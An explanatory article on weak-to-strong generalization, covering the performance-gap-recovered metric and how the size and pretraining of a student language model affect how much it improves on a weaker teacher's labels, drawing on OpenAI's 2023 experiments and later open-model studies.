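# Weak-to-Strong Generalization and the Size of the Pretrained Student Model

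## How learning from a weaker model is set up and measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model that learns a task only from the answers of a less accurate model becomes more accurate than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the term and found that on language tasks, larger students recovered a larger share of the possible improvement over their teacher. If larger students do so because of what they learned before the experiment, then experiments on small or untrained models, which take less compute, may not show how large models behave.

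A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not readily follow instructions. In fine-tuning, a second and much shorter phase, developers train the model further on examples of one task, each paired with a label, the answer the model is trained to give. In SciQ, a collection of science questions that Burns and colleagues used, each example pairs a question with a candidate answer, and the label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring that output closer to the labels, whether or not the labels are right.

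### The three-model design

Developers commonly steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they rate highly. The method depends on raters who can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues describe a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could check for safety or for faithfulness to the user's request. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes humans as "weak supervisors" of such systems. To study the problem with existing models, the researchers had a small language model supervise a larger one in place of a human.

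The design needs three models. The weak teacher is a small pretrained model that researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then predicts the answers to a separate set of examples, and these predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that researchers fine-tune on the weak labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its performance is called the strong ceiling.

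For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. A teacher that labelled its own training examples could reproduce memorised answers, making its labels more accurate than they would be on new examples. They also kept related examples, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half. The student was trained on soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities (say, 0.7 for "correct") rather than yes-or-no answers. Each of these tasks had two possible answers in equal proportion, so guessing would score 50%.

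The experiment uses correct labels only to train the teacher, train the ceiling model and score the results. For a task beyond human judgement, nobody would have these labels, so nobody could compute the ceiling. Using correct labels to decide when to stop training can also leak information about them to the student. Burns and colleagues considered this cheating, so on the language tasks they decided when to stop by the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels.

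Although the training objective rewards the student for reproducing even the teacher's errors, the student might outperform the teacher through elicitation, in which training gets a model to use knowledge it already has. A base model that can write complicated code, for example, should already represent something about whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The labels would then only need to indicate which task to perform.

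Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and human supervision of future models that bear directly on student size. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, because they learn from human text, but pretraining doesn't prepare current students to predict a small language model's mistakes. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than when humans supervise future models. The second difference is pretraining leakage. Pretraining data contain human-level answers to many of the test tasks, at least in rephrased form, so the student may have seen good performance before anyone tries to elicit it. The data would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge.

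### Performance gap recovered

Accuracy alone does not show how well a student has learned from weak labels, since a larger model would usually score higher under any training. Burns and colleagues therefore measure the student against both of the other models:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the gap between the teacher and a ceiling model trained on correct labels. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. Scores can fall outside this range. When the ceiling is above the teacher, a student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR, and one that beats the ceiling model scores more than 1. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses this scale.

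Suppose a teacher with 60% accuracy supervises two students. The small student reaches 63% and has a ceiling of 70%, so its PGR is (63 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.30. The large student reaches 75% and has a ceiling of 90%, so its PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.50. The gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling is three times as large for the large student, but its gain over the teacher is five times as large. PGR grows only when the gain grows proportionally faster than the gap, so growth in PGR is a stronger result than growth in accuracy.

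The two can also diverge. The table adds a second pair of invented students taught by the same teacher, and a case where the ceiling is close to the teacher's performance.

| Invented student | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain / room, in points | PGR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, first pair | 60% | 63% | 70% | 3 / 10 | 0.30 |
| Large, first pair | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15 / 30 | 0.50 |
| Small, second pair | 60% | 66% | 70% | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
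| Large, second pair | 60% | 72% | 90% | 12 / 30 | 0.40 |
| Narrow gap | 60% | 61% | 62% | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |

In the second pair, accuracy rises from 66% to 72% while PGR falls from 0.60 to 0.40, because the ceiling rises by 20 points and the student's accuracy by only 6. With a fixed teacher, PGR rises between two student sizes if the student's gain divided by the ceiling's gain is greater than the smaller student's PGR, and falls if it is lower. In the first pair this ratio is 12/20, or 0.60, which is above the starting PGR of 0.30. In the second it is 6/20, or 0.30, which is below the starting PGR of 0.60. Larger students can therefore be more accurate even when PGR falls, so anyone reading a falling PGR curve also needs the accuracies.

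The narrow gap also makes PGR sensitive to measurement error. With the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 62%, a student measured at 61% has a PGR of 0.50, but a measurement of 60% would make it 0 and 62% would make it 1. Errors in the ceiling can change PGR even more. With the student still at 61%, a ceiling measured at 60.5% gives a PGR of 2, and one measured at 59.5% gives −2. Errors of this size are common, since the standard error of an accuracy near 60% on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. When the gap is 30 points, a one-point error in the student's accuracy shifts PGR by only about 0.03.

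One remedy is to average before dividing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses its own version of PGR on a related problem, computes the ratio only from averaged performance scores because the values can be noisy and arbitrarily large when floor and ceiling are similar. If one task has a gain of 15 points and a 30-point gap between floor and ceiling, and another has a measured gain of 2 points and a 0.5-point gap, the separate PGRs are 0.5 and 4. Their mean, 2.25, describes neither task. Pooling the two tasks before dividing gives 17 / 30.5, or about 0.56. Burns and colleagues instead took the median across their language tasks, which also reduces the effect of a few extreme values.

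Theoretical papers usually define the measure using error rather than accuracy. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides the student's reduction in excess risk (error above the lowest achievable level) by the ceiling model's reduction. This gives the same number as the accuracy version for classification error, but may not for other loss functions. When the ceiling's loss is close to zero, high scores also bunch together. For example, a student that cuts its teacher's loss tenfold scores about 0.90, and one that cuts it a hundredfold scores about 0.99. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) consider PGR too coarse for the simplified networks they analyse.

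A high PGR also doesn't establish that weak labels were worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds an outperforming ratio, which compares the student with the same strong model fine-tuned on a small set of correct labels. If that baseline has an excess error of 20% and the student has 25%, the ratio is 0.8, and the few correct labels were the better choice.

Fine-tuning on thousands of correct labels can teach a model new things as well as elicit what it already knows, so a ceiling of 90% does not prove that the base model had enough latent knowledge to score 90%. This complicates the intuitive description that Burns and colleagues give of the ceiling, as everything the strong model "knows" about the task. It matters when researchers compare students with different amounts of pretraining, because the students may differ in both their knowledge and their capacity to learn more.

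### Three explanations of the growth with size

According to the *knowledge explanation*, larger models learn more that is relevant to the task during pretraining, so weak labels have more to elicit. But this extra knowledge also raises the ceiling, so it explains rising accuracy more easily than rising PGR. To explain rising PGR, we must also assume that larger models' knowledge is easier to elicit with weak labels. Burns and colleagues discuss this in terms of salience, the idea that a capable model may represent the desired concept so prominently that fine-tuning elicits it easily.

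This explanation predicts that a student with no pretraining will not improve on its teacher, since there is nothing to elicit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for language models, pretraining is a prerequisite for such gains. In their mathematical setting, a student without pretraining stays behind the teacher on a sufficiently hard task, even when trained on correct labels. PGR can be misleading in that situation. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 55% and a student at 52%, the formula gives −8 / −5 = 1.6, which looks like an excellent score even though the student did worse than both.

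The *copying explanation* concerns the teacher's mistakes. A student that fit unlimited weak labels exactly would agree with the teacher on everything, and PGR would be 0. Real fine-tuning makes only a few passes over limited data, so a student can learn the regular patterns in the labels without learning all of the errors. If larger students reproduced fewer of these errors, PGR would grow with student size.

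The effect can be calculated for a task with two possible answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the small student from the first pair keeps 95% of the teacher's correct answers and departs from 15% of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63. If the large student keeps 85% of the correct answers but departs from 60% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 0.51 + 0.24 = 0.75. The large student is more accurate even though it discards more correct labels. With only two answers, however, departing from a wrong answer always means giving the right one, so a student may copy fewer errors because it knows more. To separate these two explanations, researchers have to change the errors while holding the student fixed, or change the student while holding the errors fixed.

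Under the copying explanation, the expected performance of a student without pretraining depends on the kind of errors its teacher makes. If a teacher with 60% accuracy errs at random, most of its labels on any group of similar questions are still right, and a student that learns the common pattern can beat it without any pretraining. If the teacher's errors follow an easily learned rule, such as getting every unusually long question wrong, the student can learn that rule too. Larger students should keep any advantage without pretraining only if it came from their size rather than from pretrained features that made the teacher's errors hard to fit.

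The *size explanation* does not depend on pretrained knowledge. A larger network can represent patterns that its teacher cannot, and regularization, any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its labels exactly, can stop it from learning the teacher's errors. For example, early stopping ends training after the student has learned the consistent pattern but before it learns the errors. Medvedev and colleagues argue for this mechanism using random feature networks, which have two layers, with the first fixed at random values and only the second trained. Their student is stronger than the teacher only because it has more units. If this explanation is right, a student without pretraining should beat its teacher, and more units should help it do so, provided that it is properly regularized and so doesn't learn to reproduce the teacher's errors.

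All three explanations can hold at once. Pretraining may supply the features, those features may make the teacher's errors hard to fit, and a short fine-tuning run may end before the student fits them. Yao and colleagues similarly see no contradiction between their claim that pretraining is necessary in language models and proofs that untrained students can surpass their teachers. The two are compatible, because an untrained student that beats its teacher shows only that pretraining is not always required, and how much of a language model's gain comes from pretraining remains open.

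### Toy models and small pilots

Researchers use the word "small" for two kinds of experiment that support different inferences. One is the toy model, a simplified mathematical or synthetic setting in which the student has no pretrained knowledge unless researchers build in a substitute. The networks of Medvedev and colleagues have no such substitute. Another paper on the same kind of network, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), also bases strength on the number of neurons. Yao and colleagues build in a substitute by extracting the dominant direction of variation from unlabelled data and starting the student there before it sees any weak labels.

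A small pilot uses real pretrained models that are much smaller than the ones of eventual interest. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a teacher of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion, both from the openly available Qwen family. They wanted a teacher that did better than chance, fine-tuning runs of less than two hours, and a substantial gap between the two models, which also keeps the denominator of PGR away from zero. Speed is a large part of the design's appeal, since it works with any pair of models and needs no human raters.

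Unlike a random feature network, the four-billion-parameter student has been pretrained on a large amount of text. When a method that works in a pilot fails on a larger model, the cause may be a difference in the amount or accessibility of latent knowledge, in the errors, or in scale itself. With a toy model, researchers must first establish whether the mechanism that produces its gain operates in pretrained language models at all.

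## Experiments that vary the size of the student

The evidence that larger students recover more of the performance gap comes mainly from OpenAI's 2023 experiments. In those experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles, and students of every size recovered little in reward modelling. Researchers have since varied student size over much narrower ranges, using openly available models. In one of these studies, larger students recovered more of the gap under one training method and slightly less under another, with the same models, test problems and teacher.

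### The 2023 OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" teacher in the paper is a small model from the same series.

The researchers trained teachers of several sizes, then trained students of many sizes on each teacher's labels, in three settings. The language setting consists of 22 public classification datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. In the chess setting, the model reads the moves that led to a position and must write the best next move. In reward modelling, it predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions as the training signal in reinforcement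 learning from human feedback, so this setting is the closest of the three to how they steer models in practice.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's output | One of two classes | A chess move | A preference between two replies |
| Weak label | Teacher's probabilities | Teacher's most likely move | Teacher's probability |
| Data for teacher and student | Half of each dataset each | 50,000 puzzles each | Half of the comparisons each |
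| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | On held-out weak labels | None | None |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays near 10% |

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they had many orders of magnitude more compute than their teachers. PGR rose with both student and teacher size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. When the smallest teacher supervised the largest student, median PGR was only about 25%, so a median above 50% required a better teacher as well as a large student. Tuning is unlikely to explain the largest students' high PGR, because the researchers chose their training settings using smaller models and eight of the datasets, without using GPT-4.

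On chess puzzles, PGR fell for any given teacher as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. With the smallest teachers, PGR was close to zero and student accuracy hardly changed with the student's size. If student accuracy stays flat while the ceiling rises, a positive PGR falls. Burns and colleagues also saw signs of inverse scaling in the accuracy curves, meaning that a larger student may be less accurate than a smaller one.

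In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the teacher and student used similar amounts of compute, and making the student larger did not clearly improve it.

The settings also differ in how the students were trained. Chess students made five passes through their data without early stopping and learned from single moves rather than probabilities, so they had more opportunity to pick up the teacher's mistakes. This could affect the size trend, because overfitting to weak labels was worst in pairs with a large gap between teacher and student. In reward modelling, the accuracy of students in these pairs often rose at first, then dropped well before the end of the first pass.

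Burns and colleagues estimated how much overfitting lowered PGR by stopping each run at its most accurate point, which can only be found with correct labels. PGR was then about 10 points higher on language tasks than with the stopping rule they used, and about 5 points higher in reward modelling. Overfitting during training therefore explains only a small part of the poor result in reward modelling. In chess, the longer training may still have contributed to the falling curve.

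The growth in PGR is thus a result for one family of tasks, measured as the median across 22 datasets. The median can rise even if PGR falls on most of the tasks. Suppose three tasks have PGRs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 with a small student, and 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8 with a large one. The median rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although PGR falls on two of the three tasks.

The paper plots accuracy curves for each dataset. On some datasets, larger models do worse even with correct labels. The plots identify the datasets only by number, for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell whether the growth is concentrated in, for example, commonsense reasoning or ethics.

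### Size and pretraining compute

Burns and colleagues measure student size by pretraining compute. Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text that the model reads, and developers usually increase the two together. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used a simple approximation of this practice to place its own models on OpenAI's scale:

compute ∝ parameters × text, and text ∝ parameters, so compute ∝ parameters²

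Under this approximation, seven orders of magnitude of compute correspond to about 3,200 times as many parameters and 3,200 times as much text. The true split may differ, but the largest student almost certainly had far more capacity than the smallest and was trained on far more text. If pretraining is a prerequisite for weak-to-strong gains in language models, as Yao and colleagues argue, the extra text could matter as much as the extra parameters. A rising PGR curve therefore fits both the size explanation and the knowledge explanation.

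Giving every student the same amount of text would remove only part of the problem, because a larger network learns more from the same text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained models of four sizes, from 0.7 billion to 8.0 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens (words and word fragments) each. On held-out text from the same corpus, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 14.9 for the smallest model and 9.0 for the largest. Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose from 38.1% to 43.5%. Students taken from this series would therefore still differ in how much they know.

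Two models from the same experiments would allow a better comparison. A 0.7B model trained on 300 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.5 and a benchmark accuracy of 40.1%, and a 1.7B model trained on 50 billion tokens reached 12.2 and 40.1%. By these measures the two learned about the same amount in pretraining, although one has more than twice as many parameters. If the same weak teacher supervised both and the 1.7B model recovered more of the gap, its size would be the more likely cause. If the two recovered similar shares, size alone would matter little, at least over that range. Models with the same average score can still differ in what they have learned, so the two would have to perform equally well on the task used in the experiment. Burns and colleagues report results along a single axis of compute, so their results don't allow this comparison.

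### Student size and distance from the teacher

Enlarging the student while keeping the teacher fixed also widens the gap between them, and several studies find that a wide gap makes learning harder. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports both effects.

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a weak chat model writes complete responses, and a stronger chat model, the student, trains on them. The weak model has two versions, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. To produce better training examples, the method favours words to which the later version assigns a much higher probability than the earlier one does. The paper measures how often the student's responses win in comparisons on two instruction-following benchmarks.

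With Qwen2.5 models, the improvement was larger when a 3B model taught a 7B model than when a 1.5B model taught a 3B model. The paper concludes that larger students benefit more, but this comparison also changes the size of the teacher. The improvement was also larger when teacher and student were both 7B than when a 1.5B model taught a 7B model, and the paper concludes that a smaller gap between teacher and student helps. Both results would also fit a simpler explanation, that better teachers produce better students, without any effect of student size. Comparing 3B and 7B students of the same 1.5B teacher would isolate the effect of student size.

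Even that comparison could not separate the effect of the student's size from the effect of the size gap between student and teacher. With the teacher fixed, doubling the student's size also doubles the ratio of its size to the teacher's. If a larger student helps and a larger gap hurts, the observed trend is the net effect. That effect could be positive on OpenAI's language tasks and negative on its chess puzzles, where PGR was high when student and teacher were close in size and low when they were far apart.

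Relative size is also an imperfect measure of the distance between teacher and student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, paired the same 7B student with each of two mathematics teachers: a fully trained 1.5B model with 63.6% accuracy, and a 3B model from early in its mathematics training with 66.0% accuracy. The 3B teacher was closer to the student in size and slightly more accurate, but its student peaked at 73.8%, compared with 77.5% for the student of the 1.5B teacher.

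### Five model sizes on mathematics

Bao and colleagues' main experiment is the widest comparison of student sizes with open models so far. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on instructions. They then trained a teacher at each size by reinforcement learning on about 15,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and paired every teacher with every student, for a total of 25 combinations.

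In their method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution to a problem instead of training on fixed labels, such as solutions the teacher wrote. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others.

The 0.5B teacher solved 39.8% of the test problems. The peak accuracy of its students rose with their size, from 53.0% for the 1.5B model to 61.4% for 3B, 72.7% for 7B and 77.7% for 14B. These results can be converted to PGR by using the accuracy each size reaches with reinforcement learning on correct answers as its ceiling. For the two largest students in the table below, the ceiling is estimated from students with a teacher of their own size, which came within half a point of the ceiling.

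| Student of the 0.5B teacher | Ceiling | Peak accuracy | PGR | Peak after copying first | PGR after copying first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | 63.6% | 53.0% | 0.55 | – | – |
| 3B | 73.6% | 61.4% | 0.64 | 54.8% | 0.44 |
| 7B | about 81% | 72.7% | about 0.80 | 57.0% | about 0.42 |
| 14B | about 87% | 77.7% | about 0.80 | 58.3% | about 0.39 |

With on-policy distillation alone, PGR rises from 0.55 to about 0.80 and then levels off between 7B and 14B. This resembles the growth on OpenAI's language tasks, though the task and method differ.

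The columns on copying come from a variant in which the student trained for one pass on solutions the teacher had written before starting on-policy distillation. This lowered peak accuracy by 6.6 points for the 3B student, 15.7 for the 7B and 19.4 for the 14B. Larger students were still slightly more accurate, but PGR no longer grew with size and, if anything, fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Bao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so this is weak evidence of a real decline. It is much clearer that the growth disappeared, because with the same teacher the 14B student recovered about 0.80 of the gap through on-policy distillation alone and about 0.39 when it copied first.

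Training the students to copy the 0.5B teacher's solutions caused the damage. A single pass lowered every student to roughly the teacher's accuracy, and the 14B model lost 32 points. It must therefore have started at around 72%, far above its teacher. That starting accuracy already corresponds to a PGR of nearly 0.7, and on-policy distillation added only about 6 points of accuracy. Much of the growth in the table thus reflects how accurate the larger students were before training, and how well each method preserved that accuracy. OpenAI's classification experiments raise the same issue, and settling it requires a baseline measured before the student is trained on any weak labels.

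The training method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also begins with copying, and the paper's simplest baseline shows similar damage. This baseline trains the student on ordinary responses from the earlier version of the weak model. The average score of a 7B Qwen student fell from 35.2 to 23.4, close to the 22.8 of the 3B model that wrote the responses. An 8B Llama student fell from 26.5 to 14.1, well below the 21.8 of its 3B teacher. Both students were finished chat models, so they already had considerable skill that this training could damage.

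Bao and colleagues also report peak accuracy, the student's best score on the test problems at any point in training. Identifying that peak requires correct answers, and Burns and colleagues did not allow this on their language tasks. The choice matters most for pairs far apart in size, since each student's accuracy declined most clearly after the peak when it had the smallest teacher. The largest students might show less growth under a stopping rule that used only the teacher's judgements.

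#### A scaling law for student size

To predict the outcome of a run in advance, Bao and colleagues fitted an equation to their results. Let G be the student's peak accuracy as a fraction and G_T the teacher's accuracy, with S and T as the sizes of student and teacher in billions of parameters. For teachers no larger than their students, the fitted equation is

1 − G = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

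The left side is the share of problems that the student still gets wrong. With the teacher fixed, doubling the student's size multiplies this error by 2^(−0.30), or about 0.81. For the 14B student with the 0.5B teacher, the equation gives an error of 22.5%, and the observed error was 22.3%.

The form of the equation bears on the copying explanation because, when the terms multiply, the teacher's weakness causes less error in absolute terms as the student grows, and a large enough student would make almost no errors. Bao and colleagues also tried an equation in which the terms add, so that some of the error due to the teacher remains however large the student becomes, but it fitted their data less well. They therefore found no sign of a fixed limit set by the teacher for models up to 14B on these problems.

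The researchers tested the equation's extrapolation over only one doubling of student size. When they left out the 14B student and predicted its results from the smaller ones, the equation was accurate to within about half a point. The equation also predicts that PGR will approach 1, simply because the student and the ceiling model both approach 100% accuracy and therefore each other. PGR thus rises as a benchmark becomes too easy for both models. When both are near 100%, growth in PGR is poor evidence that weak supervision works better on larger models.

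Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments have the same confound as OpenAI's. They note that their models differ in training data and compute as well as in parameter count, because Qwen's developers adjusted the amount of data to the size of each model.

### Reversals with longer training and in pretraining

A student's size also affects how much it can be trained on weak labels before they begin to hurt its performance. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia families to identify the less harmful of two replies, with 4,000 examples for weak supervision. The smallest model in each family supervised three larger ones: Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, and GPT-2-Medium, Large and XL.

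With more passes through the weak labels, the students' accuracy fell towards their teachers'. GPT-2-XL, the largest in its family, eventually did worse than its teacher, GPT-2-Base, which had an accuracy of 90.95%. Yao, Yang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2-XL's greater capacity, which let it overfit the weak labels. A perfect copy of the teacher would have had the same accuracy, so GPT-2-XL must have made some mistakes that its teacher did not.

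This reversal is limited evidence because it comes from one model on one dataset, and the teacher was already so accurate that no student could have beaten it by more than about nine points. But it agrees with the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw when teacher and student were far apart in size, and it makes students of different sizes harder to compare. If every student makes the same number of passes over the training data, the largest may already be getting worse while the smallest is still improving, so the trend with size depends partly on when training stops.

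Lu and Liu found a different kind of reversal when they used teachers during pretraining. Their students started untrained and learned to predict both the actual next token and the teacher's probabilities for it. The researchers adjusted the weight on the teacher's probabilities for each teacher-student pair. Every student trained on 50 billion tokens, regardless of size.

A 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved the perplexity of a 1.7B student by 0.9%, compared with the same student trained on text alone. For the 8.0B student, every smaller teacher tested worsened its predictions of held-out text from the training corpus. With the amount of text fixed, the larger student was therefore less able to benefit from a weaker teacher by this measure.

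The result does not apply directly to weak-to-strong generalization, because these students always had the real text to learn from. The experiments tested whether a weak teacher adds anything to correct labels, and such a teacher has less to add when the student is larger. The 1.7B student gained more on text from other sources and on benchmark questions than on text from the training corpus. Even a 0.7B teacher trained on only 30 billion tokens improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, a gain that measuring perplexity alone would miss.

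### The range of later studies

Many later studies cannot show a size trend because they use only one student or several of nearly the same size. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a 0.5B Qwen model and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where the models left room for improvement. This result supports the basic phenomenon, but the study did not test a second student size. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses a single student, a 14B Qwen model, with either GPT-2 or a 1.8B Qwen model as the teacher. Anthropic used one teacher-student pair, with a 4B student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs and 15 language tasks, but all three of its students have between 7B and 9B parameters.

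The studies that do compare student sizes point in several directions.

| Study | Students | Task and training | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | GPT-4 family, seven orders of magnitude of compute | 22 language datasets | Median PGR rises |
| Burns and colleagues | Same family | Chess puzzles | PGR falls |
| Burns and colleagues | Same family | Reward modelling | PGR stays near 10% |
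| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Following instructions | Gain rises, but the teacher also changes |
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | Mathematics, on-policy distillation | Accuracy rises; PGR rises, then levels off |
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | Mathematics, after copying the teacher's solutions | Accuracy rises slightly; PGR is flat or falls |
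| Yao, Yang and colleagues | GPT-2-Medium to GPT-2-XL | Judging harmlessness, long training | The largest student falls below its teacher |
| Lu and Liu | 1.7B and 8.0B, equal text | Pretraining on text and a smaller teacher's predictions | A small gain is possible at 1.7B; a loss at 8.0B |

No sweep published since 2023 appears to cover a range comparable to OpenAI's. The largest model that Bao and colleagues used is 28 times the size of the smallest. This is a difference of just under three orders of magnitude in training compute if the amount of training text grows in proportion to parameters, or about one and a half if every model is trained on the same amount. The Pythia models that Yao, Yang and colleagues used differ in size by a factor of about 14, and Lu and Liu's models by a factor of 11.

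The later studies also use students near the bottom of OpenAI's range. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, but EleutherAI assumed it is around 2 trillion. Under that assumption and the same rule for compute, an 8B model has about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's pretraining compute and a 14B model about 1/20,000. A small model trained on an unusually large amount of text would rank higher, but still far from the top. The 2023 experiments remain the only published evidence on how PGR changes with student size over roughly the upper four orders of magnitude of compute, where OpenAI's students recovered the largest share of the gap on language tasks.

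## Experiments that hold size fixed and vary the amount of pretraining

The larger models in OpenAI's series were also pretrained on more text, so Burns and colleagues could not separate the effect of parameters from the effect of pretraining. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points in its pretraining. Researchers can separate the two effects by using these checkpoints as students, because an early checkpoint has as many parameters as the finished model but has learned much less.

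Yao and colleagues used 471 checkpoints of two models as students. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teacher, later ones succeeded, and accuracy eventually levelled off. This is good evidence that a language model of fixed size needs some pretraining to outperform its teacher, but much weaker evidence that further pretraining lets it recover a larger share of the performance gap.

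### Students from 471 checkpoints

The students were 154 checkpoints of EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The teachers were 1B models from the same families. Both tasks were reward modelling. One used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness, and the other used CAI-Harmless, a set of comparisons for harmlessness. Yao and colleagues divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples: one with correct labels, one for the teacher to label and one for testing. They trained each student for one pass over the teacher's labels and averaged the results over five random seeds.

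According to the paper's main text, the pretrained network stayed frozen, and training changed only a linear head, a final layer that turns the network's activations into a score. A frozen network cannot learn new features from the weak labels, so any difference between two checkpoints must come from pretraining. However, the appendix describes the same training as a non-linear process, which is not fully consistent with the main text.

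In both families and on both datasets, accuracy was poor at the early checkpoints, rose as pretraining continued, and then fluctuated with no clear trend. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, they report that weak-to-strong generalization essentially fails to appear in the first 15 checkpoints.

Those 15 checkpoints cover very little of the training. According to *Pythia* (2023), EleutherAI saved the models at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so steps convert to tokens as follows.

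| Pythia-6.9B checkpoint | Step | Tokens read | Share of pretraining | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11th | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 15th | 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% | 1.2 |
| 50th | 39,000 | 82 billion | 27% | 12 |
| 154th | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | 43 |

The first 15 Pythia checkpoints make up a tenth of the series but cover only 2.8% of pretraining. Pythia is also the better of the two families for determining when the change occurs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models change during pretraining, did not use the April 2024 release of OLMo-7B because it has relatively few checkpoints before step 1,000.

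The earliest students were not yet stronger than their teacher in pretraining compute, the measure that Burns and colleagues used. If the teacher was the finished Pythia-1B, which read the same 300 billion tokens, the student at the 15th checkpoint had used (6.9 × 8.4) / (1 × 300), or about a fifth, of the teacher's compute, estimated as parameters times tokens. It would have caught up after about 43 billion tokens, 14% of the way through its training. The early failures therefore show that a large, barely trained model cannot outperform a small, fully trained one. They don't show that a student can fail to beat its teacher despite having more pretraining compute.

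### Linear probes and the missing ceilings

Yao and colleagues also looked for a property that predicts how well a checkpoint will do as a student. They trained linear probes with correct labels on each checkpoint's last-token activations for 80% of the examples, then tested the probes on the rest. Probe accuracy in the final layer rose steeply and then fluctuated, much as student accuracy did.

They compared the probe with evaluation loss, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The table gives their results for the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Rank correlation measures only how similarly two quantities order the checkpoints. The table omits the minus sign from the rank correlation for loss.

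| Students and data | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The probe predicts accuracy better than loss does in three of the four cases by R², and loss is very slightly better in the other. But R² puts loss at a disadvantage, because loss drops sharply early in training and then declines slowly, so its relation to accuracy is unlikely to be a straight line. The probe's lead is smaller by rank correlation, which does not assume a straight line, and loss does better for OLMo on CAI-Harmless.

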